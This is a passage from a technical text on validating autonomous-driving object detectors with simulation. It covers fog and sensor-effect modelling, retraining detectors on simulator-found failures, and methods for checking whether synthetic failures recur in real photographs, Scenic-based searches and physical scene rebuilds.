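Comparing fog results requires knowing how dense the fog was. CARLA's own setting is a percentage, which doesn't tell the tester how far anyone could see. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, instead added fog with known visibility to 666 CARLA scenes, half of them at night. They calculated each pixel as

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*),

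where *J* is the pixel's colour in clear air, *A* the colour of the fog, *d* the distance to the object and *β* the density of the fog. The fraction *t* is the share of the original contrast that remains. Visibility is the distance at which *t* falls to 5 per cent, which is ln(20)/*β*, or about 3/*β*. For their three fogs, the formula gives the following contrast.

| Visibility | Car at 30 m | Car at 60 m | Car at 100 m |
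|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 58% | 34% | 16% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 50 m | 17% | 3% | 0.2% |

Suppose the silver hatchback is 100 brightness levels lighter than the road, on a scale of 0 to 255. In the densest fog, that difference shrinks to about 3 levels at 60 metres and to less than one at 100 metres, where the car is effectively invisible.

Panwar and colleagues label vehicles up to 100 metres away and use the same labels in clear air and in fog. This makes comparison easy, but in the densest fog some labels, like CARLA's ghost boxes, mark cars that nobody could see. The same may be true of the reconstructed KITTI drives, because Gaidon and colleagues ignored cars that were too small, heavily hidden or largely outside the frame, but don't mention ignoring cars hidden by fog. Reporting recall separately for cars that keep more than 5 per cent of their contrast in fog and cars that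 keep less would solve the problem.

### What the renderer leaves out

A difference of three brightness levels can form a clean outline in a rendered image, but random sensor noise may hide it in a photograph. The noise matters more in dim light. The number of photons a pixel collects varies by about its square root, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100. A simulator without noise therefore makes night and dense fog too easy for the detector. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that synthetic images generally vary less in fine detail than real ones, probably because their textures are plainer. Missing noise would widen that difference.

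Motion blur also grows at night, because the camera needs a longer exposure. If the vehicle turns at 20 degrees a second, objects near the centre of the image move about 220 pixels a second. They shift by a fifth of a pixel during a one-millisecond daytime exposure, but by almost 7 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure at night. The hatchback is 12 pixels wide at 100 metres, so the blur would smear it by more than half its width. Leaving out this blur makes simulated night driving too easy, especially on bends.

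A simulator that doesn't reproduce a camera's exposure control can make the test too hard or too easy. A real camera brightens its image at night, so a simulator that keeps its daytime exposure will produce images that are too dark, making the cars too hard to detect. When a low sun is in view, a real camera may darken the image and turn the car ahead into a silhouette, so the test is too easy if the simulated car stays evenly lit. Real cameras also take a moment to adjust at the end of a tunnel, which a single rendered image can't show.

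Headlights can also make a simulated night too easy or too hard. In a real camera, glare from an oncoming car can hide its body and the cars beside it, and reflections inside the lens can add bright spots elsewhere in the image. Without these effects, the simulated night is too easy. But a simulated car may also have its lights off, which removes the clearest sign that it is there and makes the night too hard. In CARLA, the tester has to switch the lights on or tell the traffic program to manage them. Fog at night is another difficulty, because real fog glows around each lamp, whereas the formula above gives it one colour throughout.

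Raindrops on the lens bend and blur part of the picture and can stay in place for many frames. Gaidon and colleagues used a simple particle effect that ignores such drops, so their rain was probably too easy in this respect. Vassilev and colleagues list water droplets on the camera, puddles and falling rain among the effects of CARLA's rain setting. Simulated rain can also be too hard if the software draws the falling streaks larger or brighter than a camera would record them.

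CARLA's camera can imitate several of these effects, including exposure control, motion blur and lens flare, but the tester has to match the settings to a particular camera. Adding the effects one at a time to the same scenes shows how much each one affects detection. If realistic noise halves recall for cars 60 metres away, the earlier night test was far too easy at that distance. To check whether the combined effects are realistic, the tester has to run matched tests in the simulator and on a proving ground in real rain or darkness.

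## Does retraining on failing scenes repair the detector?

A tester who finds scenes on which a detector fails can add them to the training images and retrain the network. The retrained detector might then handle those scenes correctly, do better on new scenes of the same kind, or do better on real roads. But it can pass the original scenes and still fail when a car moves slightly, and it can improve throughout a simulator without improving on photographs. Most of the evidence concerns the original failures and new scenes from the same simulator.

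### One round of the loop

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues tried this on SqueezeDet with their cut-and-paste generator. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the detector and score it on ordinary test images.
2. Search for counterexamples.
3. Add half of them to the training set and keep the other half for testing.
4. Retrain the detector and score it on both test sets.
5. Search for counterexamples to the retrained detector, and repeat.

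The split is needed because a network can memorise its training images, so a good score on the half it trained on would show very little.

The first SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 images, had a mean precision of 98.5 per cent and a mean recall of 98.4 per cent on 750 ordinary test images. The researchers then used each of their four samplers to collect 1,500 images on which it failed, 750 for training and 750 for testing. For comparison, they also retrained it with standard image augmentation, cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original images. The gains in the table are averages over five sets of held-out failures, one from each sampler and one mixed.

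| Change to the training set | Precision on random failures | Recall on random failures | Average gain in precision | Average gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Cropping, flipping and blurring | 69.1% | 80.8% | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Uniform random counterexamples | 76.3% | 86.7% | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Halton counterexamples | 79.2% | 86.7% | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 77.8% | 78.0% | 16.1 | 6.2 |
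| Counterexamples a minimum distance apart | 75.2% | 86.4% | 14.9 | 14.3 |

Retraining on counterexamples helped about three times as much as standard augmentation, except that counterexamples from the cross-entropy search did little to improve recall. The gains also carried over from one search method to another. Training on failures found by uniform random search raised precision on the cross-entropy failures from 37 to 59 per cent, close to the 61 per cent reached by training on cross-entropy failures.

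The repair was far from complete. After retraining on random counterexamples, the detector's mean precision on the held-out random failures was 76.3 per cent, so at least 23.7 per cent of those images still contained a wrong box. If a typical faulty image had one correct box and one wrong one, the share of faulty images was nearly half.

Part of the gain may also not come from the added images. The test images were chosen because one network failed on them. Training is partly random, so a second network trained on the same 1,500 images would probably get some of the test images right. The gain from standard augmentation includes this effect, so the 10-point difference between the two methods is a better estimate of what the counterexamples contributed.

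Another possible explanation is that the training set grew by half. Adding 750 ordinary images from the generator would have tested this. But one result suggests that quantity wasn't the main factor. When Dreossi and colleagues added only 250 images, chosen using their error table, precision on the random failures reached 74.9 per cent and recall 86.6 per cent, about the same as with 750 random counterexamples.

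### Is a longer search evidence of safety?

In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop with uniform random sampling. In each cycle they trained four versions of the detector, adding counterexamples equal to 8, 17, 35 or 50 per cent of the training set, then searched for new failures of the best version. The table shows the best version from each cycle.

| Detector | Precision and recall, ordinary images | Precision and recall, its own new counterexamples | Time for the search |
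|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5%, 98.4% | 69.6%, 79.8% | 6 hours |
| After one cycle | 98.8%, 99.1% | 59.2%, 84.1% | 14 hours |
| After two cycles | 99.0%, 99.4% | 53.1%, 70.2% | 26 hours |
| After three cycles | 99.7%, 99.7% | search abandoned | over 50 hours |

On ordinary images, precision stayed at or above 98.3 per cent in all 12 retrained versions of the detector, and recall rose in every one. New failures also became harder to find, which Dreossi and colleagues call "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance".

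The low scores on new counterexamples are consistent with this, because the search keeps only images that the detector fails on. Even an excellent detector would score badly on its own counterexamples. However, the scores show that the remaining failures were not getting milder.

The search times are more informative, because uniform random sampling finds failures in proportion to how common they are. In a separate run, the original detector failed on 1.03 per cent of random images. Assuming every search needed the same number of failures and every image took equally long, the search times imply that this rate fell to about 0.44 per cent after one cycle, 0.24 per cent after two and, judging by the abandoned search, below 0.12 per cent after three. These rates would mean that the detector improved greatly on images from the same generator.

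The time it takes to find a failure after retraining is weak evidence of safety on the road. Every image came from the generator's small library of backgrounds and car pictures, and a network that has trained on its failures three times may have learned those particular backgrounds and cars. Search time also depends on the search method and the computer, so the failure rate on random scenes would be a better measure.

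Some old failures also came back. The best detector of the second cycle had a precision of 86.5 per cent on the held-out counterexamples from the first cycle. The four versions trained in the third cycle scored between 71.1 and 83.8 per cent on the same images, although their training set still contained the earlier counterexamples. A tester should therefore keep every old set of failures and run the detector on it again after each retraining, as programmers rerun tests for bugs they have fixed.

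### Repairing the car that SqueezeDet counted as three

Fremont and colleagues started their repair from a single image in which SqueezeDet detected one car as three. They traced the failure partly to how close the car was to the camera, then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and retrained the network. They tried three kinds of replacement images and scored each network on 400 general test images with one to four cars.

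| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The test images contained about 1,000 cars. If the percentages are totals over all of them, retraining with the close-car images cut wrong boxes from about 191 to 132 but raised missed cars from 73 to 84, while retraining with copies of the failing image raised wrong boxes to about 249. Whether fewer wrong boxes are worth more missed cars depends on the vehicle, since a wrong box can cause needless braking and a missed car can cause a crash.

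Fremont and colleagues give no spread for these figures, but in their overlap experiments, precision typically varied by one to several points between training runs. The 1.1-point gain from the shallow-angle images could therefore easily be due to chance. The 4.5-point gain from close cars is more likely to be real.

They attribute the harm done by the copies to overfitting, and the training schedule shows how it could happen. The network trained on 20 images at a time for 10,000 steps, or 200,000 images in total, counting repeats. A tenth of the training set was made from one picture, so about 20,000 of those images showed the same car in the same place on the map. The easiest way to reduce the network's error on them was to learn that car and that background, which cropping and blurring don't change. The copies also replaced 400 images of other cars in other places, which made the training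 set less varied.

The 400 close-car images all showed a car near the camera, the suspected cause of the network's mistake, but differed in everything else, including the car's model, colour and surroundings. Closeness was therefore what the network could learn from them. Also requiring a shallow angle reduced that variety and probably excluded close views in which the network was making the same mistake.

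Standard augmentation hurt the detector here because Fremont and colleagues made 400 versions of a single image, whereas it helped Dreossi and colleagues because they altered 750 different images.

### New poses of a known bus, or a new bus

How broadly retraining fixes a network's errors depends on what varies among the new training images. For example, Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs plus 1,300 misclassified images of each of their 30 objects in unusual poses. They then tested the network on a million new random poses of each object, and on seven new 3D models from the same classes, such as a different school bus.

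| Objects | Errors before | Errors after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 in the training set | 99.7% | 6.7% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Seven new ones | 99.8% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 33.3% |

A confident error is a wrong label to which the network gave a probability of at least 0.7. The network learned to recognise the 30 objects in almost any pose, including poses that were not in its training data. But it still failed to recognise a bus with different paint and proportions in nine poses out of ten, so it had mostly learned those particular objects.

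Even the small gain on new objects may partly reflect how the training images were set up. The researchers had put the unusual poses in 30 extra classes, and all the renders had a plain grey background. As they point out, the network could have used the grey to tell renders from photographs, which would have left it only 30 classes to choose from. Guessing among 30 is right about 3 per cent of the time. The network was right on 10.8 per cent of the new objects' poses, so it had learned a little more than how to spot a render. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that many more 3D models would help, but they couldn't test this because no large collection of good enough models existed.

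This result is also relevant to the two SqueezeDet repairs. Dreossi and colleagues used the same 36 car pictures for training and testing, and Fremont and colleagues used the same 13 car models, so their results show improvement on new arrangements of known cars. To find out whether a repair extends to other cars, a tester could leave three of the 13 models out of the training images and score the detector on those three separately. The tester could do the same with backgrounds.

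### Gains on real images

None of these three retraining experiments measured its gain on photographs. Dreossi and colleagues used only synthetic images so that training and test data came from the same source, and left real images to future work. More recently, researchers have used synthetic images to target a known weakness and tested the result on real images.

Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) come closest to the pose problem in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*. They deliberately created a weakness by training YOLOv8 on night-time infrared images of eight types of vehicle, leaving out every view at roughly a right angle to the ones they kept. Then they rendered the missing views in a game engine. On real images of those views, mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose by 4.6 points to 94.6 per cent.

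They gained another 1.5 points by editing the 3D models so that the network confused fewer vehicle types. To find which parts of a vehicle caused the confusion, they hid random parts of an image about 1,000 times and recorded how the network's score changed. They then made distinctive parts more realistic and blurred or varied the parts that two vehicles shared. Because they chose these edits by studying the network's behaviour on test images, some of this gain may be specific to that test set. The same eight types appeared in training and testing, so the experiment shows that renders can supply missing views of a known vehicle, but not that they help with an unfamiliar one, which is where Alcorn and colleagues' repair failed.

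Synthetic training data for driving detectors usually adds rare kinds of object. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 40,000 synthetic folding road signs and 20,000 synthetic warning tripods to a set of real driving images in which such objects were rare. Average precision on the rare classes rose by 3.5 per cent and average recall by 4.0 per cent. *SynthDrive* also trained a 3D detector on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings. Adding 20 per cent more images, all synthetic, raised its mean average precision by 2.1 per cent overall and by 4.0 per cent for motorcycles. *VERIA* (2026) inserts synthetic objects into real scenes and checks the appearance and geometry of each one before using it. This also improved detection of rare classes, on nuScenes and a second collection.

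A detector can also be weak in a particular location. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) targeted a region missing from the real training images by generating images from a simulated copy of it. The researchers trained two three-dimensional detectors on different mixtures of training data and tested them on real recordings from the region. The table gives mean average precision.

| Training images | DETR3D | PETR |
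|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target region | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Real, from elsewhere | 40.0% | 50.6% |
| Synthetic, without the copy of the region | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| Synthetic, with the copy of the region | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Best mixture | 51.0% | 55.8% |

Adding the copy of the region to the synthetic training set raised the detectors' scores by about 15 points. DETR3D then did better than when trained on real images from elsewhere, while PETR did slightly worse. Training on the best mixture beat training on real images from elsewhere by 11.0 points for DETR3D and 5.2 for PETR. Hardly any of that gain came within 15 metres, where both detectors already did well. Beyond 15 metres, DETR3D gained 9 to 10 points and PETR about 5.

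Synthetic images can also show which real images to collect for retraining. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used generated images to find the kinds of scene in which detectors missed vehicles seen from above. They then labelled about 2,000 real images each of urban, industrial and desert areas and added them to much larger real training sets. In the best case among several detectors and data sets, average precision rose by 13 per cent. This approach needed far fewer new images than untargeted collection. For a rare event such as an overturned lorry, however, 2,000 real images may not exist.

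### When synthetic images make the detector worse

Generated images don't always help. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) turned CARLA scenes into realistic video in nine ways. They added about 900 frames from each version to a detector's training images, using the same frames and boxes each time so that only the appearance differed. They trained each detector six times and tested it on real KITTI pedestrians. The best version made almost no difference, and poorer ones lowered average precision by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

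Versions that preserved the pedestrians' posture more faithfully tended to do less harm. Including real video when training the generator roughly halved the loss. The experiment shows that correct boxes and realistic-looking pictures don't guarantee a benefit. It isn't direct evidence against targeted repair, because the frames were not aimed at any known weakness of the detector.

The method of inserting an object into an image can matter as much as the choice of object. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) reports that a detector for general objects scored 37.4 per cent when trained on real images alone, 34.9 per cent when plain cut-and-paste images were added, and 50.4 per cent when the added cut-and-paste images were made with a diffusion model. Dreossi and colleagues made their counterexamples by plain cut-and-paste, so their gains of 14 to 16 points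 may not hold on photographs.

### How to mix in real images

A small number of real images can make synthetic ones much more useful, particularly if the network trains on the real ones last. *How much real data do we actually need* (Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of combining them, using a small detector suited to a car's processor. Mixed training uses both kinds throughout, while fine-tuning trains the network on synthetic images first and then briefly on real ones. The table gives results for cars in real street images from KITTI and a similar collection. The synthetic images came from Synscapes, a set of highly realistic rendered streets.

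| Training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All the real images | 62.4% | 36.4% |
| A tenth of the real images | 57.8% | 31.1% |
| The same tenth, mixed with synthetic images | 56.9% | 29.7% |
| Synthetic images, then fine-tuning on the tenth | 60.9% | 37.5% |

The scores look low because they are averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95 and over many confidence thresholds. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the real images worked nearly as well as using all of them. Mixed training did slightly worse than training on that tenth alone.

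The pattern was similar with two other synthetic sets and two other real ones. In all nine combinations of synthetic and real sets, fine-tuning raised recall for cars compared with training on a tenth of the real images alone, while mixing lowered it. Mixing often raised precision, however. Nowruzi and colleagues also concluded that variety in the synthetic images matters more than realism.

More real data is still generally better. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports tests of a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. On fully real test data, the detector's score rose roughly linearly with the share of real data in training. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite a study in which a large set of simulated military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real images to learn from.

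This suggests repairing the detector by training it on the synthetic counterexamples first and finishing with ordinary real images. But the final stage could undo the repair. If sideways cars appear only in the synthetic images, fine-tuning on normal traffic may teach the network to ignore them again. Keeping some of the counterexamples in the final stage should reduce that risk, and retesting the detector on the old counterexamples would show whether the repair lasted.

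### Checking a repair on the road

Suppose a search in a simulator shows that a detector misses cars half hidden behind vans. To find out whether synthetic images repair this on real roads, the tester could train four versions of the detector on the same real images. One gets nothing extra, and the others each get 1,000 more images:

- ordinary synthetic traffic
- synthetic cars half hidden behind vans
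- real cars half hidden behind vans

If ordinary synthetic traffic helps as much as the targeted images, the gain comes from extra data and the search for failures added nothing. Comparison with the version trained on real hidden cars shows how much of the possible gain the renders achieve. Mital and colleagues did not make the first comparison, so renders from other angles might have produced some of their 4.6-point gain.

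The tester needs to evaluate all four versions on two real test sets, one of cars half hidden behind vans and one of ordinary traffic. Both sets are needed because an average over ordinary traffic would hide a successful repair, while hidden cars alone would not reveal damage elsewhere. *SafeFix* (2025), which applies the same kind of repair to image classifiers, measures both overall accuracy and the failure rate on the rare cases that the repair targets. The tester should also train each version several times, because most of the gains measured on real roads are small enough to be confused with variation between training runs.

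## Does a particular synthetic failure recur in a real image?

A detector that misses a simulated silver hatchback standing at an angle, half hidden behind a van, may still find a real car in the same position. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and describes two ways a simulator can mislead. In a false alarm, the failure occurs only in simulation, so engineers spend their time on a flaw in the simulator. In false confidence, a failure that occurs in reality doesn't appear in simulation. Checking a known synthetic failure against real images can reveal a false alarm, but to find false confidence, the tester also has to check scenes in which the detector succeeded.

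No photograph will match a rendered image exactly, so the tester has to decide what counts as the same failure. The tester can reasonably count a failure as the same if the detector makes the same kind of error, such as missing a half-hidden car, on a real image with the same arrangement of cars. There are four ways to check this.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
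| Find a matching photograph | That the failure occurs only in rendered images, if the detector fails on the photograph too | That a detail missing from the labels, such as the car's colour, explains a different result |
| Render a recorded scene and compare the detections | That a different arrangement of cars explains a different result | That the renderer is less accurate for scenes nobody has recorded |
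| Rebuild the scene physically | That the failure occurs only in rendered images, with more of the details matched | That small differences in position, light or timing changed the result |
| Make the rendered image more realistic | That the failure depends on the visual flaw that was removed | That both versions share another flaw |

### Searching photographs with a Scenic program

A tester who found the failure with a Scenic program can use the same program to search a collection of labelled photographs. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, define a match as a label that the program could have generated, meaning that it has a probability density above zero. Take this program, adapted from one of their examples:

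```
ego = new Car on road
other = new Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (other in intersection)
```

The label of a photograph lists the position, heading and type of each object, including the car that carried the camera. The search program checks these features one at a time, in the order in which they depend on each other:

1. It pairs each object in the Scenic program with an object of the label.
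2. It checks whether the camera car's recorded position is on a road.
3. It checks whether that car faces the direction of traffic, which is Scenic's default.
4. It checks whether any distance between 4 and 10 metres would put the second car at its recorded position.
5. It checks the second car's heading, and then the requirement that the car isn't in an intersection.

If a check fails, the search tries another pairing, and it rejects the label when no pairings are left.

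A constraint solver, which determines whether any values of the unknowns can make a formula true, does the checking. For the second step, the formula is

On(road, *x*, *y*) ∧ *x* = *x*₀ ∧ *y* = *y*₀,

where (*x*₀, *y*₀) is the recorded position. If the formula can be true, the search fixes the position at its recorded value and moves on, which keeps the later formulas short. A single formula for the whole scene was too large to solve for anything but toy examples.

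Some features have to be checked together. If a program picks a random spot on the kerb and places two cars relative to it, the label records the cars but not the spot, so the solver has to find one spot that is consistent with both cars' positions.

This definition of a match allows a photograph to contain extra objects and ignores any feature that the labels don't record. The experiment used nuScenes, whose labels don't include a car's colour or model, so a tester couldn't use them to search for white cars or a particular hatchback.

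In other respects the definition is strict. Read literally, `ahead of` puts the second car exactly on the first car's centre line, so a real car 20 centimetres to the side wouldn't match. The tester has to add some tolerance, and one of the researchers' programs allows an offset of up to a metre to either side. Normally distributed noise would add too much tolerance, because its density is never zero, so every position would match.

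### What the search found in 700 images

Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 nuScenes images from Boston, each with at most four labelled objects. Three people looked through the same images for five scenarios, and an image counted as a human match only if all three chose it.

| Scenario | Chosen by all three people | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
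| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, with another vehicle nearby | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The search found every image that the three people had agreed on. Of the 16 extra images in the first scenario, 8 were real matches that the people had missed. The other 8 were false matches caused by label errors, such as a pedestrian labeled as being in an intersection who was on the pavement beside it.

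Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes, so all five together took at least 68 minutes. The people needed about an hour each. At this scale the search saved effort but not time. With a million images, though, a search running on many computers would be much faster than a person.

The experiment tested only the matching. Kim and colleagues didn't run a detector on the images they found, so the experiment doesn't show that any synthetic failure recurs in a real image. They describe that last step as straightforward. Running the detector is easy, but interpreting the result takes some care.

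When a scenario has few correct matches, a detector can pass on all of them and still have a high failure rate. If it passes on all 50 correct matches for the first scenario, its failure rate on such scenes is probably below 6 per cent, by the formula used earlier for scenes without a failure. If it passes on both matches for the fourth scenario, the rate could be as high as 78 per cent. Both figures assume that the images are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same few seconds of driving.

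The tester also needs to compare half-hidden cars with fully visible ones at the same distance. Suppose the detector misses the half-hidden car in 12 of 40 matching photographs. This confirms that it sometimes misses real cars in this arrangement, but not that the arrangement causes the misses. If it also misses 12 of 40 fully visible cars, hiding half the car made no difference. If it misses only 2 of them, the synthetic failure probably reflected a real weakness.

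### Searching video

Some failures, such as losing a car as it changes lane, only show up across several frames. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the search to labelled video in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*. Their software turns each road user's behaviour in the Scenic program into a state machine, with states such as "follow lane" and "change lane". It then slides a window along the video's labels and checks whether the state machines could have produced all the behaviour recorded in that window.

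On four scenarios with five nuScenes videos each, the search classified 16 of the 20 videos correctly. GPT-4o classified 12 correctly and Claude 3.5 classified 9, though these models also had to show which object in the video filled which role. The search's errors again came from the labels of what each vehicle was doing, which a separate network had estimated. That network labelled one car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when the car only turned left.

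The 2025 experiment didn't run a perception model on the matching videos either, so neither paper reports a synthetic failure that recurred. The search also slows down sharply when scenes contain more objects, because it may have to try every way of pairing them. With eight objects there can be 40,320 pairings, and the search reached its 10-second time limit.

### Recorded drives, rendered again

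A tester can avoid the search by rendering a copy of a real recording, so that every car in the copy has a known counterpart in the recording. Gaidon and colleagues built their five KITTI copies this way in 2016. They took the cars' positions from the labels, placed trees and buildings by hand, and positioned the sun by comparing shadows, which took about one working day per drive. The weather variants described earlier all start from these copies.

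The table shows the precision and recall of their Fast R-CNN on each real drive and its copy, with the first of their two tracking programs.

| Drive | Precision, real | Precision, copy | Recall, real | Recall, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 93.1% | 98.4% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| City road and busy intersection | 99.6% | 98.6% | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Busy intersection, camera stationary | 98.8% | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
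| Forest road | 95.2% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Motorway | 94.4% | 99.3% | 90.0% | 86.1% |

Average recall was 88.1 per cent on the real drives and 86.7 on the copies, a difference of only 1.4 points. Within individual pairs the difference was larger, at 2.4 to 6.0 points, with recall sometimes higher on the real drive and sometimes on the copy. Gaidon and colleagues had also tuned the tracking program's settings for each pair, partly to make the two results similar, so other settings might have given a larger gap. Cabon and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 and again showed that settings exist for every pair that give high and similar tracking scores, which is a weaker result than similar scores with settings chosen in advance.

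Identical recall on real and rendered images wouldn't show that the detector missed the same cars in both. On average, it missed 11.9 per cent of the real cars and 13.3 per cent of the rendered ones. If the copies contained the same cars as the real images, the detector could have given the same result for between 75 and 99 per cent of them. Gaidon and colleagues noticed that most of the differences involved hidden, small or cut-off cars, which matter most to a tester looking for failures. They attribute much of the gap to inconsistent hand labels.

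In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) compared the detections themselves. They used NeuRAD, a neural rendering method that learns a scene from camera and lidar recordings. For each of 111 nuScenes drives, they trained NeuRAD on some of the images and had it render the views in the rest. They then ran three detectors that estimate each object's 3D position on both the real and rendered versions of those views.

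They measure detection agreement by treating the detections on the real images as ground truth and scoring the detections on the rendered images against them, then swapping the two and averaging the scores. The scoring rule gives half its weight to finding the same objects within 2 metres and half to properties such as size, direction and speed, so an agreement of 76.6 doesn't mean 76.6 per cent of the boxes matched.

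| Detector | Mean average precision, real | Mean average precision, rendered | Detection agreement | Agreement after training on rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% | 13.5% | 46.3 | 58.7 |
| PETR | 38.6% | 20.2% | 55.4 | 70.7 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% | 29.1% | 76.6 | 78.9 |

PETR and BEVFormer did about equally well on real images, but their agreement differed by 21 points. Good agreement for one detector therefore doesn't mean a renderer is suitable for testing another. Most of the lost accuracy came from missing or extra detections. Agreement also fell with distance, so a missed car 40 metres away in one of these renderings is weaker evidence of a real failure than one 10 metres away.

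These conditions also favour a renderer. The researchers left out night drives and heavy rain because no neural rendering method could handle lens flare or spray. Each rendered view lay between real images used to train NeuRAD.

The last column shows that training can make detectors less sensitive to the flaws of rendered images. Their remaining failures are then more informative, but the retrained network is a different detector. PETR's score on real images fell from 38.6 to 35.1 per cent after this training. If the manufacturer installs the original network in its cars, testing the retrained one could miss some of the original's failures.

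### Counting disagreements car by car

Agreement can be high even when few failures recur, because most of it comes from cars that are easy to detect. These invented results for 1,000 cars show how.

| | Missed in the photograph | Found in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the rendered image | 40 | 60 |
| Found in the rendered image | 30 | 870 |

The detector gives the same result in the rendered image and the photograph for 910 of the 1,000 cars, or 91 per cent. But only 40 of its 100 synthetic misses recur in the photographs, so the other 60 are false alarms. The tester needs this 40 per cent recurrence rate, rather than the overall agreement, to judge whether a synthetic failure is likely to be real. The detector also misses 30 cars in the photographs that it finds in the rendered images, which are cases of false confidence.

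In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) count both kinds of disagreement. They define four ways in which a synthetic image can be faithful to a real one: it can have similar pixels, produce similar activity inside the network, produce similar detections, or lead to the same safety-relevant mistakes. The last requires the least similarity in appearance. The detector can even find a car in one image and miss it in the other, as long as the car is too far away to matter for safety.

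They tested this on 90 KITTI photographs with three detectors: an SSD, a Faster R-CNN and an FCOS. They treated a car as relevant to safety if it was large enough in the image. They made the synthetic images from the photographs so that each pair showed the same scene. One set imitated the look of CARLA, and two others came from an image generator that followed either the outlines in the photograph or its estimated depths.

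The CARLA-style images generally gave the fewest disagreements. With Faster R-CNN, they gave 215 to 244, depending on the image settings, while the depth-based images gave 592 to 610. Cheng and colleagues don't publish how many cars the detectors missed in both images, so we can't work out what share of the synthetic misses recurred. The CARLA-style images kept the layout of real photographs, so scenes built in CARLA itself may do worse.

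The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreements by adjusting contrast, brightness and sharpness. For FCOS on the CARLA-style images, the best of 125 settings gave 105 disagreements and the worst gave 123. The best setting differed between detectors. They chose the settings on the same 90 pairs they used to measure improvement, so some of the improvement may disappear on new images. They planned to test this on separate images later.

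In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) use a similar comparison to choose between methods of making synthetic images. They pair individual rocks in real and synthetic pictures of lunar terrain and compare a detector's performance on the two rocks in each pair.

### Rebuilding the scene

A tester can also recreate the failing scene physically. Sorokin and Friedl did this in their 2026 study of systems that answer questions about a car's interior. They randomly picked 53 rendered scenes from both failed and passed tests and recreated them in a real vehicle with three people, a baby doll, a suitcase and other props, which took up to six hours. Three other people judged that all 53 recreations showed the same scene as the rendered image.

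The researchers then ran a BMW prototype on both versions and compared its answers on 12 features of each scene. For 89 per cent of the features, the answers were either right in both versions or wrong in both. For features such as the driver's gender and expression, only 2 per cent of the answers differed. Seat belts worn over a black shirt and suitcases partly hidden by the front seats caused more trouble.

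The 89 per cent agreement has the same weakness as the 91 per cent in the invented table. If the prototype had got 5.5 per cent of the features wrong in each version, and never the same ones, the agreement would also have been 89 per cent. Choosing both failed and passed scenes was still a good decision, because it makes it possible to detect false confidence as well as false alarms. The study tested a vision-language model on objects within arm's reach, so the figure shouldn't be applied to car detectors.

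Other physical tests have had mixed results. OpenCLIP failed on Ruan and colleagues' difficult poses, described earlier, every time in computer-made images but only about half the time with real objects. Leclerc and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their simulated debugging predicted how the classifier behaved in the physical world.

Rebuilding a traffic scene takes much more work. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this on a test track in California, but they tested a whole vehicle, not a camera detector. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that used lidar to detect obstacles. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on.

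They simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario on a digital copy of the track. About 2 per cent were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. They then repeated two of the unsafe versions and five of the safe ones on the real track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
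| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was useful for choosing tests. If its results were unrelated to those on the track, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, assuming independent runs. But one rebuild isn't enough to dismiss a failure. If a failure recurs in five out of eight runs, a single run will look safe 38 per cent of the time, and three runs will all look safe about 5 per cent of the time.

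Some of the variation came from the equipment. The dummy's platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone had to trigger it by hand when a timer ran out. The driving software also took slightly different paths in five simulations with identical settings. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half day.

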